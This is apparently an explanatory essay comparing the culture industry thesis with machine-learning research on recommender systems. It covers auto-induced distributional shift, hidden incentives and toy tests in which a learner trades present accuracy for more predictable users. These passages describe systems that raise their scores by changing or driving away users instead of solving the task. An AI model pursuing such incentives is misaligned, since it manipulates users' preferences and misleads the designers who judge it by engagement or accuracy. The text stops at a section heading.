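# Manufactured Preferences: The Culture Industry Thesis and Preference Shift in Recommender Systems

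## What is being compared, and what would count as anticipation

The culture industry is a term for commercially produced mass culture (film, radio, magazines, hit songs) viewed as a single system. Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno, two German philosophers in American exile, introduced the term in 1944 and claimed that this system manufactures the public demand it uses to justify itself. Since about 2020, machine learning researchers have described something that looks much the same in recommender systems, the software that selects which songs, videos or posts each user of an online service sees. Whether Horkheimer and Adorno anticipated this problem, or only made an assertion that happens to resemble it, depends on what each side claims and on what counts as anticipation.

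Film and radio companies defended their standardised products by saying that the public wanted them and accepted them with little resistance. In *The Culture Industry* (1944), Adorno and Horkheimer reply that the companies create this want. Companies supply a narrow range of goods, people come to want what they get, and companies then cite that want as their reason for supplying it. Adorno and Horkheimer call this a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need". The need is retroactive because it follows the supply it is said to cause.

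The machine-learning claim starts from a scoring rule. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Accuracy can rise because the predictions get better, or because the users become easier to predict. If changing users raises the score, training that favours higher scores may produce a system that changes them, even if nobody intends it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, obtained such a system in a simulation with political content.

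Both claims can be illustrated by a listener who comes to like a song after hearing it repeatedly. In 1944, a radio station plays a new song thirty times a week. A listener who was indifferent to it starts humming it and asks for it by name, and the station's manager counts her request as evidence that the public likes such songs. Eighty years later, a streaming service puts a song at the top of another listener's screen. She plays it several times and comes to like it, and the service uses the log of her plays to predict what she will like next. Both listeners really do like the song by the end, and the dispute is about what their liking can justify.

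### The chapter and its setting

Horkheimer had directed the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, a centre for Marxist scholarship, since 1930. Adorno had trained as both a composer and a philosopher, and had taught at Frankfurt's university for only two years when the Nazis expelled him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno*, they wrote the book that contains the chapter in California between 1939 and 1944. Schmidt (1998), in *Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment*, a history of the book's origins, places them in the hills just outside Hollywood, close to the film industry they were describing.

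The text exists in two versions. In December 1944 friends and associates of the Institute received a mimeographed typescript of more than 300 pages, titled *Philosophische Fragmente*. The Amsterdam publisher Querido brought out a revised version in 1947 as *Dialektik der Aufklärung* (*Dialectic of Enlightenment*). Comparing the two, Schmidt found that Adorno had toned down the Marxist vocabulary ("capitalism" became "the economic system", for instance) and removed the signs that the work was unfinished. The 1944 chapter on the culture industry ended with the words "to be continued", and the preface promised a later treatment of the positive aspects of mass culture. Adorno cut both in 1947, and the promised treatment never came. The printed book therefore looks like a finished theory, although it first circulated as a fragment, and this matters when drawing definitions from it.

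Adorno and Horkheimer were writing about the media of the early 1940s: sound film, radio, magazines, hit songs, soap operas, and cartoons. They expected television, which was still on its way, to make matters worse. They stress that radio listeners, unlike telephone subscribers, cannot answer back. Companies learned about their audiences from box-office receipts and from research departments that sorted consumers by income. No company could record what an individual listener heard and use that record to adjust what she heard next.

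### How a recommender works

A recommender works with a stock of items (songs, films, news stories), a population of users, and a record of which users responded to which items. It uses the record to estimate how a particular user would respond to an item she has not yet encountered, for example how likely she is to play a song to the end. It then ranks the available items, usually by that estimate, and shows her the top few. Kasirzadeh and Evans give Netflix, YouTube and Twitter as examples.

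Designers also need a measure of whether one version of the system works better than another. They usually use engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes or watch time. A service can easily measure engagement for every user every day, which it can't do for enjoyment or regret.

The system is then retrained. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a study based on a field experiment, gives the standard description of this loop, in which what the algorithm shows affects what users do, and their behavior becomes training data for the next update. A song that never reaches the top of anyone's screen gets few plays, so the updated system has little basis for promoting it.

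This loop can go wrong without changing anybody's taste. The same study describes an "embedding bias", a gap between the system's estimate of what users like and what they actually like, which fresh data allowed the system to correct. The worry about preference shift, a change in what a user wants, is instead that the estimate becomes accurate because the user's preferences have changed to match it. Either process could produce a log in which plays cluster on whatever the service promotes.

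### Myopic and long-horizon learners

A simple recommender treats each recommendation as a separate prediction. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, treats recommendations as a sequence in which earlier ones affect later ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans set out the parts for a media recommender:

- The state is what the system has on record at a given moment, for example clicks in each category of content over the last hour, six hours and day.
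- The action is the item, or bundle of items, that the system recommends.
- The reward is a number computed from engagement, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- The discount factor, written γ (gamma) and normally between 0 and 1, sets how much a future reward counts against an immediate one.

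The learner's task is to find a way of acting that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the present recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next, and so on. If γ is 0, every term after the first is zero and the learner is myopic, meaning that its training counts only the immediate result of each action. If γ is close to 1, later results count nearly as much as immediate ones, and the learner has a long horizon.

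An invented example shows why this matters. A listener plays 60% of the folk songs that a service recommends to her and 30% of the hip-hop. Suppose that one hip-hop recommendation raises her rate for that genre to 90% from then on. Over three recommendations, the expected number of plays is 0.6 each time for folk, and 0.3, then 0.9, then 0.9 for hip-hop. A myopic learner recommends folk because 0.6 is more than 0.3. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is about 1.63 for folk and 1.84 for hip-hop, so a long-horizon learner recommends hip-hop. The totals are equal when γ is roughly 0.62. The sum has no term for her taste, so the change in it appears only as more expected plays later. She may welcome the change, but the arithmetic would be the same if the second genre were conspiracy videos.

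Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) report in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders had traditionally been myopic, but that companies including YouTube and Meta were adopting reinforcement learning to raise long-term engagement. They argue that such systems have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Krueger and colleagues point out that a myopic learner has no such incentive, because changing the user can increase its reward only later.

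A system with no incentive to change people can still change them. A myopic service that plays folk every day may deepen a listener's attachment to folk as a by-product, and Carroll and colleagues accept that myopic systems can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. The distinction also matters for the culture industry thesis, since a film studio might shape its public's taste on purpose, or do so incidentally and profit from the result.

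### Four meanings of "demand"

Both arguments turn on what people want, and "demand" can mean at least four things here.

"Preference" can mean what people choose, which is what box-office receipts and click logs record. Choice depends on the menu, and this is explicit in the model that Carroll and colleagues use. A user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item is a list of features, x. The item's value to the user is uₜᵀx, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The user picks from the slate of items on the screen, so a different slate can lead to a different choice even when uₜ has not changed.

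"Preference" can also mean what people want now, which an observer has to infer. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the difficulty with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both students, but Alice is more likely to open an article on federal politics next.

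A third meaning is what people would want if the service had shown them other things or the radio stations had been less alike. No log contains this. Carroll and colleagues approximate it by asking how preferences would develop under a recommender that picks items at random. Adorno and Horkheimer rely on something similar when they write that the control of individual consciousness has already suppressed the need that might have resisted central control. Both sides need this third meaning, because to say that a system has shifted someone's preferences is to compare what she wants now with what she would have wanted otherwise.

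Last, "demand" is sometimes confused with what is good for people. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on which human values AI systems should follow, argues that preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, even when they are at their most coherent. If that is right, satisfying a preference may be a bad idea even if nobody tampered with it. Tampering also doesn't show that the new preference is bad, since a listener whom an algorithm has steered towards Bartók may be better off for it.

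Much of the dispute over mass culture comes from switching between these senses. A company that defends its output with ticket sales or watch time has evidence about what people choose, but usually presents it as evidence of something more. Critics can make the opposite mistake when they judge that a product is bad for people and conclude that people do not really want it.

### Influence and anticipation

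Whether an old text influenced later work is a separate question from whether it was right about a later problem. Influence can be traced through citations and borrowed terms. The reference lists of Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and Carroll and colleagues contain no work by Adorno, Horkheimer or anyone else in the Frankfurt School, the circle around the Institute. The three papers draw instead on Eli Pariser's 2011 book on filter bubbles, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warnings about recommenders, and an economic theory of how people come to choose their own preferences. Three papers are a small sample, and ideas can spread without being cited, but there is no sign of direct influence.

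Adorno's name also appears outside that literature. *Recommended Selves* (2026), on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, lists a book by him, but the book is *The Jargon of Authenticity*. A French text, *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025), cites the culture industry chapter and finds the beginnings of an analysis of today's internet users in it, since they use algorithms while the algorithms collect data on them. This is a later reader's judgement, and it concerns data collection more than changes in what people want.

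Schmidt cautions against this sort of hindsight. Historians of political thought have learned not to expect John Locke to settle present-day disputes, and Schmidt suggests reading Horkheimer and Adorno the same way. He is tempted himself, because people who willingly wear a manufacturer's logo make the chapter look prescient. But he also notes that Adorno's disgust at Toscanini's radio concerts had become hard to understand by 1998. Any long polemic will look prophetic to a reader who notices only what it got right, so it is better to set the standard for anticipation before looking for matches.

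### Four tests

Since no line of influence can be shown, the case for anticipation has to rest on what the 1944 text contains. Four tests seem reasonable.

- Same loop: the text should describe the whole circle, in which supply changes wants, changed wants show up in behaviour, and suppliers use that behaviour to decide what to supply next. The complaint that bad songs corrupt their hearers is at least as old as Plato and covers only the beginning of it.
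- Mechanism: the text should say by what process supply changes wants, and what keeps the circle turning. Krueger and colleagues had to write such a process into their simulation, as a rule that showing people an article raises their interest in similar ones.
- Contrary observation: the text should allow a reader to work out what would count against it. When Adorno and Horkheimer write that consumers would probably not lose very much if most cinemas and radio stations closed, they come near to a prediction. When they add that the industry colours people's speech and gestures in nuances that nobody can yet explain experimentally, they move away from one.
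- Rival explanations: the claim should differ in its consequences from the alternatives. A song's growing popularity might mean that exposure has changed taste, or that producers have got better at guessing a taste that was there already, or that listeners who disliked the song have switched off.

A text could pass only some of these. One that described only the loop, for example, would anticipate the structure of the problem without explaining it.

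The newer work faces the same questions. A simulation passes the tests of loop and mechanism almost automatically, because its programmers decide how simulated users respond to what they see. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift in their model occurs by construction. As late as 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the degree of manipulative influence on real users' preferences had yet to be measured. A lack of field data therefore cannot by itself disqualify the older thesis, though the thesis might be disqualified if there were no way to gather such data.

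## Horkheimer and Adorno: how mass culture produces its own demand

The film and radio companies of the early 1940s gave a technical explanation for why their products were so alike. They said that millions of people wanted entertainment and only mass reproduction could supply it, so identical needs had to be met with identical goods. A few studios and stations served a widely scattered public, which they said required central planning. They also claimed that they were only following consumers' needs.

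Adorno and Horkheimer deny that the technology of film and radio requires sameness. They attribute the sameness to how the economy uses that technology, which the economically strongest decide. In *On Popular Music* (1941), written with George Simpson's assistance, Adorno adds that savings in production can't explain why hit songs were alike. Standard parts make a car cheaper to build, but composers of hit songs still worked by hand, and tunes that broke the usual pattern would have cost no more to produce.

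On the claim about consumers, Adorno and Horkheimer agree that the public likes what it gets, but they dispute whether the demand came first. Bucher, in *Ambivalenz der Kulturindustrie*, gives the German for their circle of manipulation and retroactive need as *Zirkel von Manipulation und rückwirkendem Bedürfnis*. *Rückwirkend* ordinarily means "retroactive" but literally means "acting back", so the German also suggests that the need affects later supply.

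The strength of this reply depends on the account of how supply changes wants. Adorno and Horkheimer never set out that account in order, but a reader can draw five mechanisms from the chapter, and Adorno's essay on popular music adds detail to several of them.

### How supply changes wants

Repetition teaches audiences what to expect. Adorno and Horkheimer write that viewers know as soon as a film begins who will be rewarded or punished. A trained listener guesses the rest of a hit song from its first notes and feels flattered when the guess is right. If much of the pleasure lies in guessing correctly, an unfamiliar kind of song offers less of it.

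Adorno notes that the chorus of a hit had thirty-two bars and a melody that stayed within an octave and one note. Listeners learned to treat such conventions as the natural language of music, so when an arranger put in a strange chord, they heard it as a spiced-up version of the chord they expected. According to Adorno, this training began before the industry reached listeners, with nursery rhymes, Sunday-school hymns and the tunes that children whistle on the way home. He accepts that the public may originally have wanted familiar-sounding music, and that standardised production then made the wish permanent.

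Companies also exclude untried work as a risk. Film producers distrusted any manuscript not backed by a bestseller, and high advertising rates kept outsiders from reaching the public by other means. According to Adorno, song publishers once competed freely, and each hit led to hundreds of imitations, until certain patterns became standard. The standards became "frozen", in Adorno's term, when a few large organisations took them over and refused to promote anything else. Listeners cannot acquire a taste for music they never hear, so this refusal affects demand even if repetition has no psychological effect.

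These two mechanisms do not explain why people don't switch off the radio. Adorno and Horkheimer attribute this to work. People come home from a factory or an office wanting relief from boredom, but they are too tired for the effort that anything really new takes. They settle for something easy, such as a familiar tune with one small surprise. It soon bores them and they want another. Adorno concludes that people clamour for what they are going to get anyway, because the same economic order has shaped both the songs and the tired people who listen to them.

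This part of the argument places some of the responsibility outside the culture industry, since record companies don't set working hours. It also implies that people with absorbing jobs should want something different from their evenings. In "Free Time", an essay from the late 1960s, Adorno used himself as the contrasting case. He wrote that interviewers kept asking about his hobbies, but he had none because he took music and reading as seriously as his profession. He called this a privilege. One case proves little, but testing the argument would require comparing people like him with people whose jobs are less absorbing.

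The fourth mechanism is sorting consumers into types. Adorno and Horkheimer say that studios made A films and B films, and publishers sold magazines at different prices, mainly to classify their customers. Everyone was supposed to choose, as if spontaneously, the category that companies had prepared for them. Adorno's musical example shows how sorting could create a preference. Radio listeners around 1940 could choose between "swing" and "sweet" dance bands, led by men such as Benny Goodman and Guy Lombardo. Adorno compares the choice to a multiple-choice questionnaire, on which listeners had to mark one answer and could not remain indifferent. A listener who marked "swing" then had a taste to defend. Adorno thought that the two styles offered much the same material under different trademarks, and he called such surface differences pseudo-individualisation. The example is weaker if the styles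 differed in substance, as swing fans would have argued.

Finally, cultural products come already interpreted. Immanuel Kant held that to perceive the world, the mind must fit raw impressions under general concepts, a procedure he called schematism. Adorno and Horkheimer claim that industry now does this for its customers. A sound film moves so fast that viewers must stay alert to follow it and have no time to reflect on it, and its stock situations leave them nothing to classify. Adorno writes that in popular music "the composition hears for the listener". If people lose the habit of working out what they hear, music that requires this effort will seem unrewarding, and they will want more of the kind that doesn't.

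Adorno and Horkheimer add that the make-up of the films is enough to explain the decline of imagination, without any psychology. This goes too far, because close study of a film can show how much it leaves to the viewer's imagination, but finding out whether an ability fades with disuse requires studying people.

### A hit song, from first broadcast to proof of demand

Adorno came to the United States in 1938 to take a part-time job that Horkheimer had arranged for him on the Princeton Radio Research Project, under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, he was responsible for the project's music study. *On Popular Music* is mainly about plugging, the trade's term for playing one song over and over until it succeeded. Adorno widened the term to cover all the promotion around a song, including the announcer's patter and the band leader's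 fame. He limits himself to theory and refers readers to a study by Duncan MacDougald for the facts of the trade. His account of the listener is therefore an analysis of what probably goes on in people's heads, without interviews to support it.

Suppose that a publisher receives a hundred songs in a year, seventy of which follow the standard pattern. It picks ten to promote, all from the seventy. One of the ten is a lament for a lost girl, with the usual thirty-two bars and one odd chord near the end of the chorus. Adorno thought that publishers looked for this combination because a song had to resemble the current hits to sell without effort, and needed one feature of its own to be remembered.

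The publisher arranges for well-known bands to play the song, for radio stations to broadcast it and for a film to include it. A woman who has come home tired has the radio on while she cooks, and she barely notices the first few broadcasts. After a week the tune seems vaguely familiar, as any song of its type might. Then she hears the odd chord and suddenly recognises the song. Remembering its title reminds her that thousands of other people know it too. (Adorno attributed the sudden success of "Deep Purple", previously a little-known piano piece, partly to the addition of lyrics.) She is pleased with herself for knowing the song, and because she can hum it whenever she likes, it feels like something she owns. Eventually she attributes the pleasure of recognising the song to the song itself and decides that it is good.

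Adorno distinguishes five components here: vague memory, identification, labelling, pride in knowing the song, and the transfer of that pride to the song. He warns that they are interwoven in reality and doubts that they occur in any chronological order.

Repetition also makes a song seem popular. Announcers introduce it as the latest smash hit, and listeners, who hear it everywhere, assume it already is one. Adorno compares this to an advertisement that calls a brand of soap famous. Listeners agree because they have heard the name on the air so many times, but the soap's fame consists only of these announcements. Adorno insists that repetition alone would not make listeners like the song. They would find the same tune unbearable if a neighbour played it on the piano as often as the radio did. On his account, recognition turns into liking only when a powerful organisation backs the song.

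She asks the station to play it again and buys the sheet music. The station manager counts her request, and the publisher counts her purchase. By the end of the year, two of the ten promoted songs have become hits. All ten followed the standard pattern, so both hits did too. The publisher concludes that the public wants the standard pattern and chooses next year's ten songs accordingly. The sales are real and correctly counted, but the publisher promoted no unusual songs, so it has no evidence of how well they would have sold.

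Adorno argues that the industry can't keep a song popular for long, because a song needs attention to sell and that attention wears it out. Publishers therefore flood the market with new songs and soon drop them. Listeners come to find last year's rhythms "corny" and make fun of music they used to love, which Adorno interprets as revenge for having been forced to like it. This turnover doesn't break the circle of manufactured demand, because the new songs also have thirty-two bars and listeners still want that type of song from year to year.

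Adorno overstates one step when he writes that any song that meets the minimum requirements can become a success if publishers, bands, radio and films co-operate closely enough. He gives no count of heavily promoted songs that failed, and in the invented case eight out of ten fail. But the circle does not depend on this claim, because all the hits will come from the publishers' ten songs even if the publishers have no idea which ones will succeed.

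### What box-office receipts can prove

Companies offered just this kind of record in their defence. Adorno and Horkheimer reply that the public's attitude, which ostensibly and actually favours the system, "is a part of the system and not an excuse for it". They accept that people really do like the films, but deny that a liking the system has helped to produce can justify the system. Similarly, a school that teaches only French will probably find that its pupils prefer French novels to German ones. The pupils really do prefer them and may have good reasons, but the school can't use this preference to justify not teaching German. The argument removes this justification, but it does not show that the films are bad or that the pupils would have enjoyed German more.

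Adorno and Horkheimer also compare audience demand to a vote. Audiences, they write, call for Mickey Rooney in preference to the tragic Greta Garbo, and for Donald Duck instead of Betty Boop, and the industry "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired". The industry does submit, since a studio can't keep a star in favour once the public tires of her. The studio that has her under contract loses money, which Adorno and Horkheimer treat as a legitimate expense for the system as a whole. The companies, however, drew up the list of candidates, and years of earlier films formed the voters' expectations. Audiences can therefore move profits from one studio to another, but they can't choose a kind of film that no studio has made.

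Some people buy cinema tickets for reasons unrelated to the film. The chapter mentions a housewife who goes to sit in the dark for a few hours with nobody watching her, and unemployed people who go to keep warm in winter and cool in summer. The studio counts their tickets as demand for whatever was on the screen.

According to Adorno and Horkheimer, the film industry reorganised itself shortly before the First World War and could expand as it did because it deliberately accepted the public's needs as recorded at the box office. The pioneers of film had hardly thought this necessary. Adorno and Horkheimer conclude that the industry's power "resides in its identification with a manufactured need" and not in a simple contrast to it. They explicitly reject a picture of all-powerful companies facing a powerless public. Companies would meet resistance if they fought their audience's wishes, but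 they meet very little when they follow wishes that their own earlier films helped to form. The more faithfully they follow those wishes, the more settled the wishes become.

This passage supports the thesis better than any other in the chapter, but it is also the most awkward for it. If audiences in 1912 had wants of their own, which the studios discovered by counting tickets, then the studios did not manufacture those wants. The same history would fit the view that film companies had become better at finding out what people liked. The best answer comes from Adorno's account of how musical standards became fixed. On this account, the original taste can be entirely independent of the industry, but the industry makes that taste persist after people might have moved on. This claim is more modest than the chapter's rhetoric suggests, and it is easier to defend.

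The circle also doesn't require anyone to intend the result. Adorno and Horkheimer say that the industry appears to plan how people perceive things, but that the power of society forces this role on it, and that commercial agencies only seem to be in command. Adorno remarks that film companies don't need to bribe the journalists who promote a new actress, since the journalists already think as the companies do. The circle can continue through decisions such as a publisher avoiding a risky song, a journalist writing what readers enjoy, and a listener asking for the tune she knows. The chapter also mentions deliberate policy, in particular executives' shared determination to let nothing through that differs from their own rules and their own ideas about consumers.

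### Consumers who see through the product

In the chapter's last sentence, Adorno and Horkheimer call it the triumph of advertising that consumers feel compelled to buy and use the industry's products "even though they see through them". The subtitle, "Enlightenment as Mass Deception", suggests instead that the public has been fooled.

Adorno had worked this out earlier in the case of jitterbugs, the fanatical followers of swing. He thought they whipped up their own enthusiasm, parodied it while they danced, and could switch it off whenever they liked, so he objected when people compared them to insects that fly at a light. Whipping up the enthusiasm took willpower, because they half knew that something about their pleasure was "phony". He thought ordinary listeners were under a milder form of the same pressure. A person who disliked the current hit seemed to be quarrelling with millions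 of others and admitting that she could not have fun. Listeners dealt with this discomfort by getting angry at whoever pointed out that they were being manipulated.

Ordinary deception stops working once people learn the truth. Someone who learns that an expensive face cream is mostly lard stops buying it. The consumers Adorno describes already see through what they are sold and keep buying, because they are tired, because everything else on offer is similar, or because they want to belong. If he is right, exposing the industry's methods will not change much, and an audience's sophistication is no evidence against the thesis. But if both enthusiasm and mockery count as signs of manipulation, it becomes hard to say what a free listener would do differently.

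In the 1960s, a study by the Institute for Social Research surprised Adorno. It examined how the German public reacted to the wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands and the German diplomat Claus von Amsberg, which all the mass media covered at length. The researchers expected people to take the event as seriously as the media did. In "Free Time" Adorno reports that the interviewees enjoyed it as a unique occasion, but that many suddenly became realistic when asked about its political significance. He described this as a split consciousness and admitted that the Institute's expectations had been too simple. The finding tells us little about how common this reaction was, because Adorno left out the proportion of people who answered this way, and the Institute had postponed the full analysis. It is more interesting as a correction to his earlier work with Horkheimer. He says that when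 they coined the term "culture industry" they had not been able to see this problem properly, and that a critic of the industry easily comes to believe in its total control.

### Adorno's later versions

Adorno returned to the thesis several times after 1944. One example is "Service to the customer", a short piece from his book *Minima Moralia* that Verso has reprinted as *Theodor Adorno on the culture industry's mimetic regression*. Adorno argues there that the industry, which claims to be guided by its customers, counterfeits their reactions more than it adapts to them. It behaves as if it were a delighted customer itself. He compares film-makers to adults who give a child a dubious present while making the happy face they want the child to make.

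Recorded laughter in television comedies is a later example. Viewers hear an audience laughing before they have decided whether the joke is funny, and many of them laugh too. The recording implies an agreement that did not exist at first, and viewers create it by joining in. An announcer who introduces an unknown song as a smash hit can make it popular in the same way.

Adorno then concedes that in a stable system the industry can count on people's agreement, so it mostly repeats that agreement as a ritual and seldom has to produce it. This moves the emphasis from creating wants to maintaining them. It would also make the process hard to observe, since a single film would have little visible effect on viewers who were already trained.

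In his 1963 essay *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, Adorno says that he and Horkheimer had written "mass culture" in their drafts. They replaced it with "culture industry" because defenders of the industry could take "mass culture" to mean a culture that arises spontaneously from the masses, a modern kind of folk art. He uses "industry" loosely, to refer to standardised products and organised distribution much more than to production, which often remained individual.

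Adorno says bluntly in the essay that customers are the industry's object rather than its subject, although the industry would have everyone believe that the customer is king. He concedes in the same paragraph that the industry could scarcely exist without adapting to the masses. He reconciles the two claims by saying that companies treat the public's mentality as given and unchangeable, and strengthen it by doing so. American film producers had said that their pictures had to take account of the level of eleven-year-olds, and Adorno thought they would very much like to turn adults into eleven-year-olds. A producer with a poor opinion of the audience might make films to match, and an audience that saw nothing else might come to justify that opinion. Adorno admitted that research had not yet produced an airtight case for such effects, and relied for the time being on the proverb that steady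 drops hollow the stone.

Adorno concedes more to opponents of the thesis in two essays from the late 1960s. In one of them, "Transparencies on Film," he calls it undeniable that commercial cinema corresponds to what consumers want. He immediately adds that it may give them an unconscious standard of what they do not want, namely anything different from what they are shown now. He also says that critics who look only at production should not take the match between films and wishes for granted, because nobody has studied carefully enough how audiences receive the films. A film's official moral may not reach them at all. A story that condemns wild parties still has to show the parties, and viewers may enjoy these more than the condemnation. Adorno even credits films with teaching young couples across Europe to kiss in the street without embarrassment.

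"Free Time" applies the argument to camping. Among the German youth movements, sleeping under the stars had been a protest against bourgeois family life. When those movements died out, an industry sold tents and motor caravans to people who still wanted to sleep outdoors. Adorno states that the industry could not have forced people to buy this equipment if they had not already had some longing for freedom, and that business used, extended and reproduced that longing. Here the need clearly existed before the product, and the industry changed its form and size.

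### A weak reading and a strong one

The thesis therefore has at least two versions. In the weak version, what companies offer affects what people come to want, but people also have wants of their own that companies must take into account. In the strong version, everything people want from culture is a product of the system that supplies it. Adorno moves between the two versions in both his early and his late work.

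| Text | For the weak reading | For the strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adorno, 1941 | Some of the wishes that standardised production made permanent may first have come from the public. | Customers are products of the same mechanisms that determine how companies make popular music. |
| Adorno and Horkheimer, 1944 | Simple obedience has not yet replaced demand. | Capitalist production so confines consumers that they fall helpless victims to what is on offer. |
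| Adorno, 1963 | The industry could scarcely exist without adapting to the masses. | Conformity has replaced consciousness. |
| Adorno, late 1960s | Business needed an existing longing before it could sell camping. | The forces that people try to escape in their free time also shape the will they believe to be free. |

If the weak reading is right, a radio station that changed its programmes would change its listeners' tastes gradually and unevenly, and some listeners would resist. On the strong reading, it is hard to see where resistance could come from. The strong reading also conflicts with much of what Adorno and Horkheimer themselves report. If audiences wanted whatever they got, studios would not need to watch the box office, the public could not drop a star whom a studio was still trying to sell, and nobody could see through the products. In 1963 Adorno wrote that a deep, unconscious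 mistrust explains why people have not all come to accept the world as the culture industry presents it.

One defence of the absolute statements is that Adorno did not intend them as measured descriptions. J. M. Bernstein, who edited a collection of Adorno's essays on the subject, describes his fragmentary style as a set of differing perspectives, each something of a theoretical caricature, which together make up a complex portrait. That would explain why some sentences flatly contradict each other a page apart, but it also means that readers can't take any one of them as the thesis. The claim that no need remains which might resist central control works as a caricature of a society in which resistance has become difficult, but it is false as a statement about what listeners wanted in 1944, if only because some of them were already laughing at the previous year's songs.

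## Auto-induced distributional shift: how a predictor gains by changing its users

On the weak reading of the culture industry thesis, companies profit from tastes they helped to form, whether or not anyone planned it. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues showed how a machine-learning system could come to gain in a similar way, and gave the problem its present name, auto-induced distributional shift. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had presented a first version of the idea at a 2019 workshop, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

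Theories of machine learning usually assume that a system does not affect the source of its data. Recommenders violate this assumption, because what a service shows people can change what they like or drive them away. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change that a learning system's own outputs cause in its input data. The "distribution" is the mix of users and responses in the data, for example how many jazz fans visit a music service and how often they play what it recommends.

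In cases like news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues consider it a form of cheating for a click predictor to gain accuracy by changing its users, since the system changes the task instead of solving it. The designers rewarded accuracy without specifying how the system should achieve it, and they could not realistically score every possible method. Replacing clicks with human ratings doesn't remove the problem, because a system could also raise its ratings by changing what the raters like.

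ADS can be helpful or harmful. When a collision warning system works, it changes its own data, because drivers brake and the collisions it predicted don't happen. In medicine the same effect can be dangerous. One model predicted a low risk of pneumonia for asthmatic patients, whose risk was low only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the prediction and treated them less aggressively would have made the prediction false. Researchers had studied such shifts before 2020, but Krueger and colleagues asked when a learning algorithm will exploit them.

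### Different users or different tastes

A service's data can shift because different people use it (covariate shift) or because the same people respond differently (concept shift). If x is a user and y is her response, covariate shift is a change in P(x), the probability of encountering each kind of user, and concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of each response from a given kind of user.

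Suppose a music service has 100 equally active listeners. It predicts the choices of fifty jazz fans correctly 90% of the time and those of fifty listeners with mixed tastes 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If forty of the listeners with mixed tastes get bored and leave, accuracy rises to about 83%, although nobody's taste has changed. If all fifty stay but come to like jazz, and the service then predicts their choices correctly 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 85%. Someone who looked only at the accuracy score could not tell whether listeners had left or their tastes had changed.

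Only concept shift resembles the retroactive need that Adorno and Horkheimer described. Covariate shift is like a radio station whose remaining listeners like its songs because everyone else has switched off. Krueger and colleagues treat both as plausible explanations of filter bubbles, where people mostly encounter opinions like their own. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderates. If moderates are harder to predict, a recommender's accuracy improves as they leave.

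For concept shift, Krueger and colleagues rely on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before. Psychologists have found this effect with fake news stories, even after a single exposure. Krueger and colleagues presume that exposure also raises people's interest in similar stories. This is plausible, but the experiments they cite measured belief rather than interest.

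### Incentives that training does not find

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than it would by chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

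The news service has an incentive to drive away its unpredictable moderate readers, because its predictions would be more accurate without them. This incentive can stay hidden if the learner is myopic, because the gain from a reader's departure comes later. Even if the incentive is revealed, the learner might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to predict which articles drive moderates away, or because changing their interests raises accuracy more.

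Krueger and colleagues consider hidden incentives useful. If designers can hide a system's incentive to change users, they don't have to foresee every way it might manipulate people. But designers who don't know they depend on this protection could remove it with a routine change to the training method. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to giving a learner an incentive to keep preferences fixed, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

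### Two small tests

To find out which training methods keep the incentive hidden, Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In the ordinary game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent's reward depends on its present move and its last one:

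| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected at the last step | −1 | −1/2 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 at the current step, whatever it did at the previous step, and raises its reward by 1 at the next step, whatever it does then. Constant cooperation earns the agent 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for constant defection.

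With a discount factor of γ, the later gain is worth γ, so cooperating is the better choice when γ is greater than 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which should make the agent defect, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test. The word "cooperate" is misleading here because it refers to the behaviour designers want to avoid, which is accepting a worse result now to make the future easier. A recommender would do this if it gave up some clicks today to have more predictable users tomorrow.

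In the other test, the system predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at each step. Both have an average of zero. The variance of y₂, which measures how widely it scatters, is always 1. The variance of y₁ is either σ² or zero, depending on a hidden state. If the system's prediction for y₂ is greater than 0.5, the hidden state at the next step is the one in which y₁ is always zero. The score is the squared error, so the best prediction for both numbers at the present step is zero.

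Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ raises the expected squared error on y₂ from 1 to about 1.25, but removes an expected error of σ² on y₁ at the next step. This lowers the total error if σ² is greater than about 0.25. If σ² is 1, for instance, a system that always predicts zero for both has a total expected error of 2 per step once the variable state sets in. A system that keeps its prediction for y₂ just above 0.5 has a total of about 1.25. It predicts y₂ less accurately than it could, but its total error is lower because its own predictions have made y₁ trivial to predict.

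### Selection among learners

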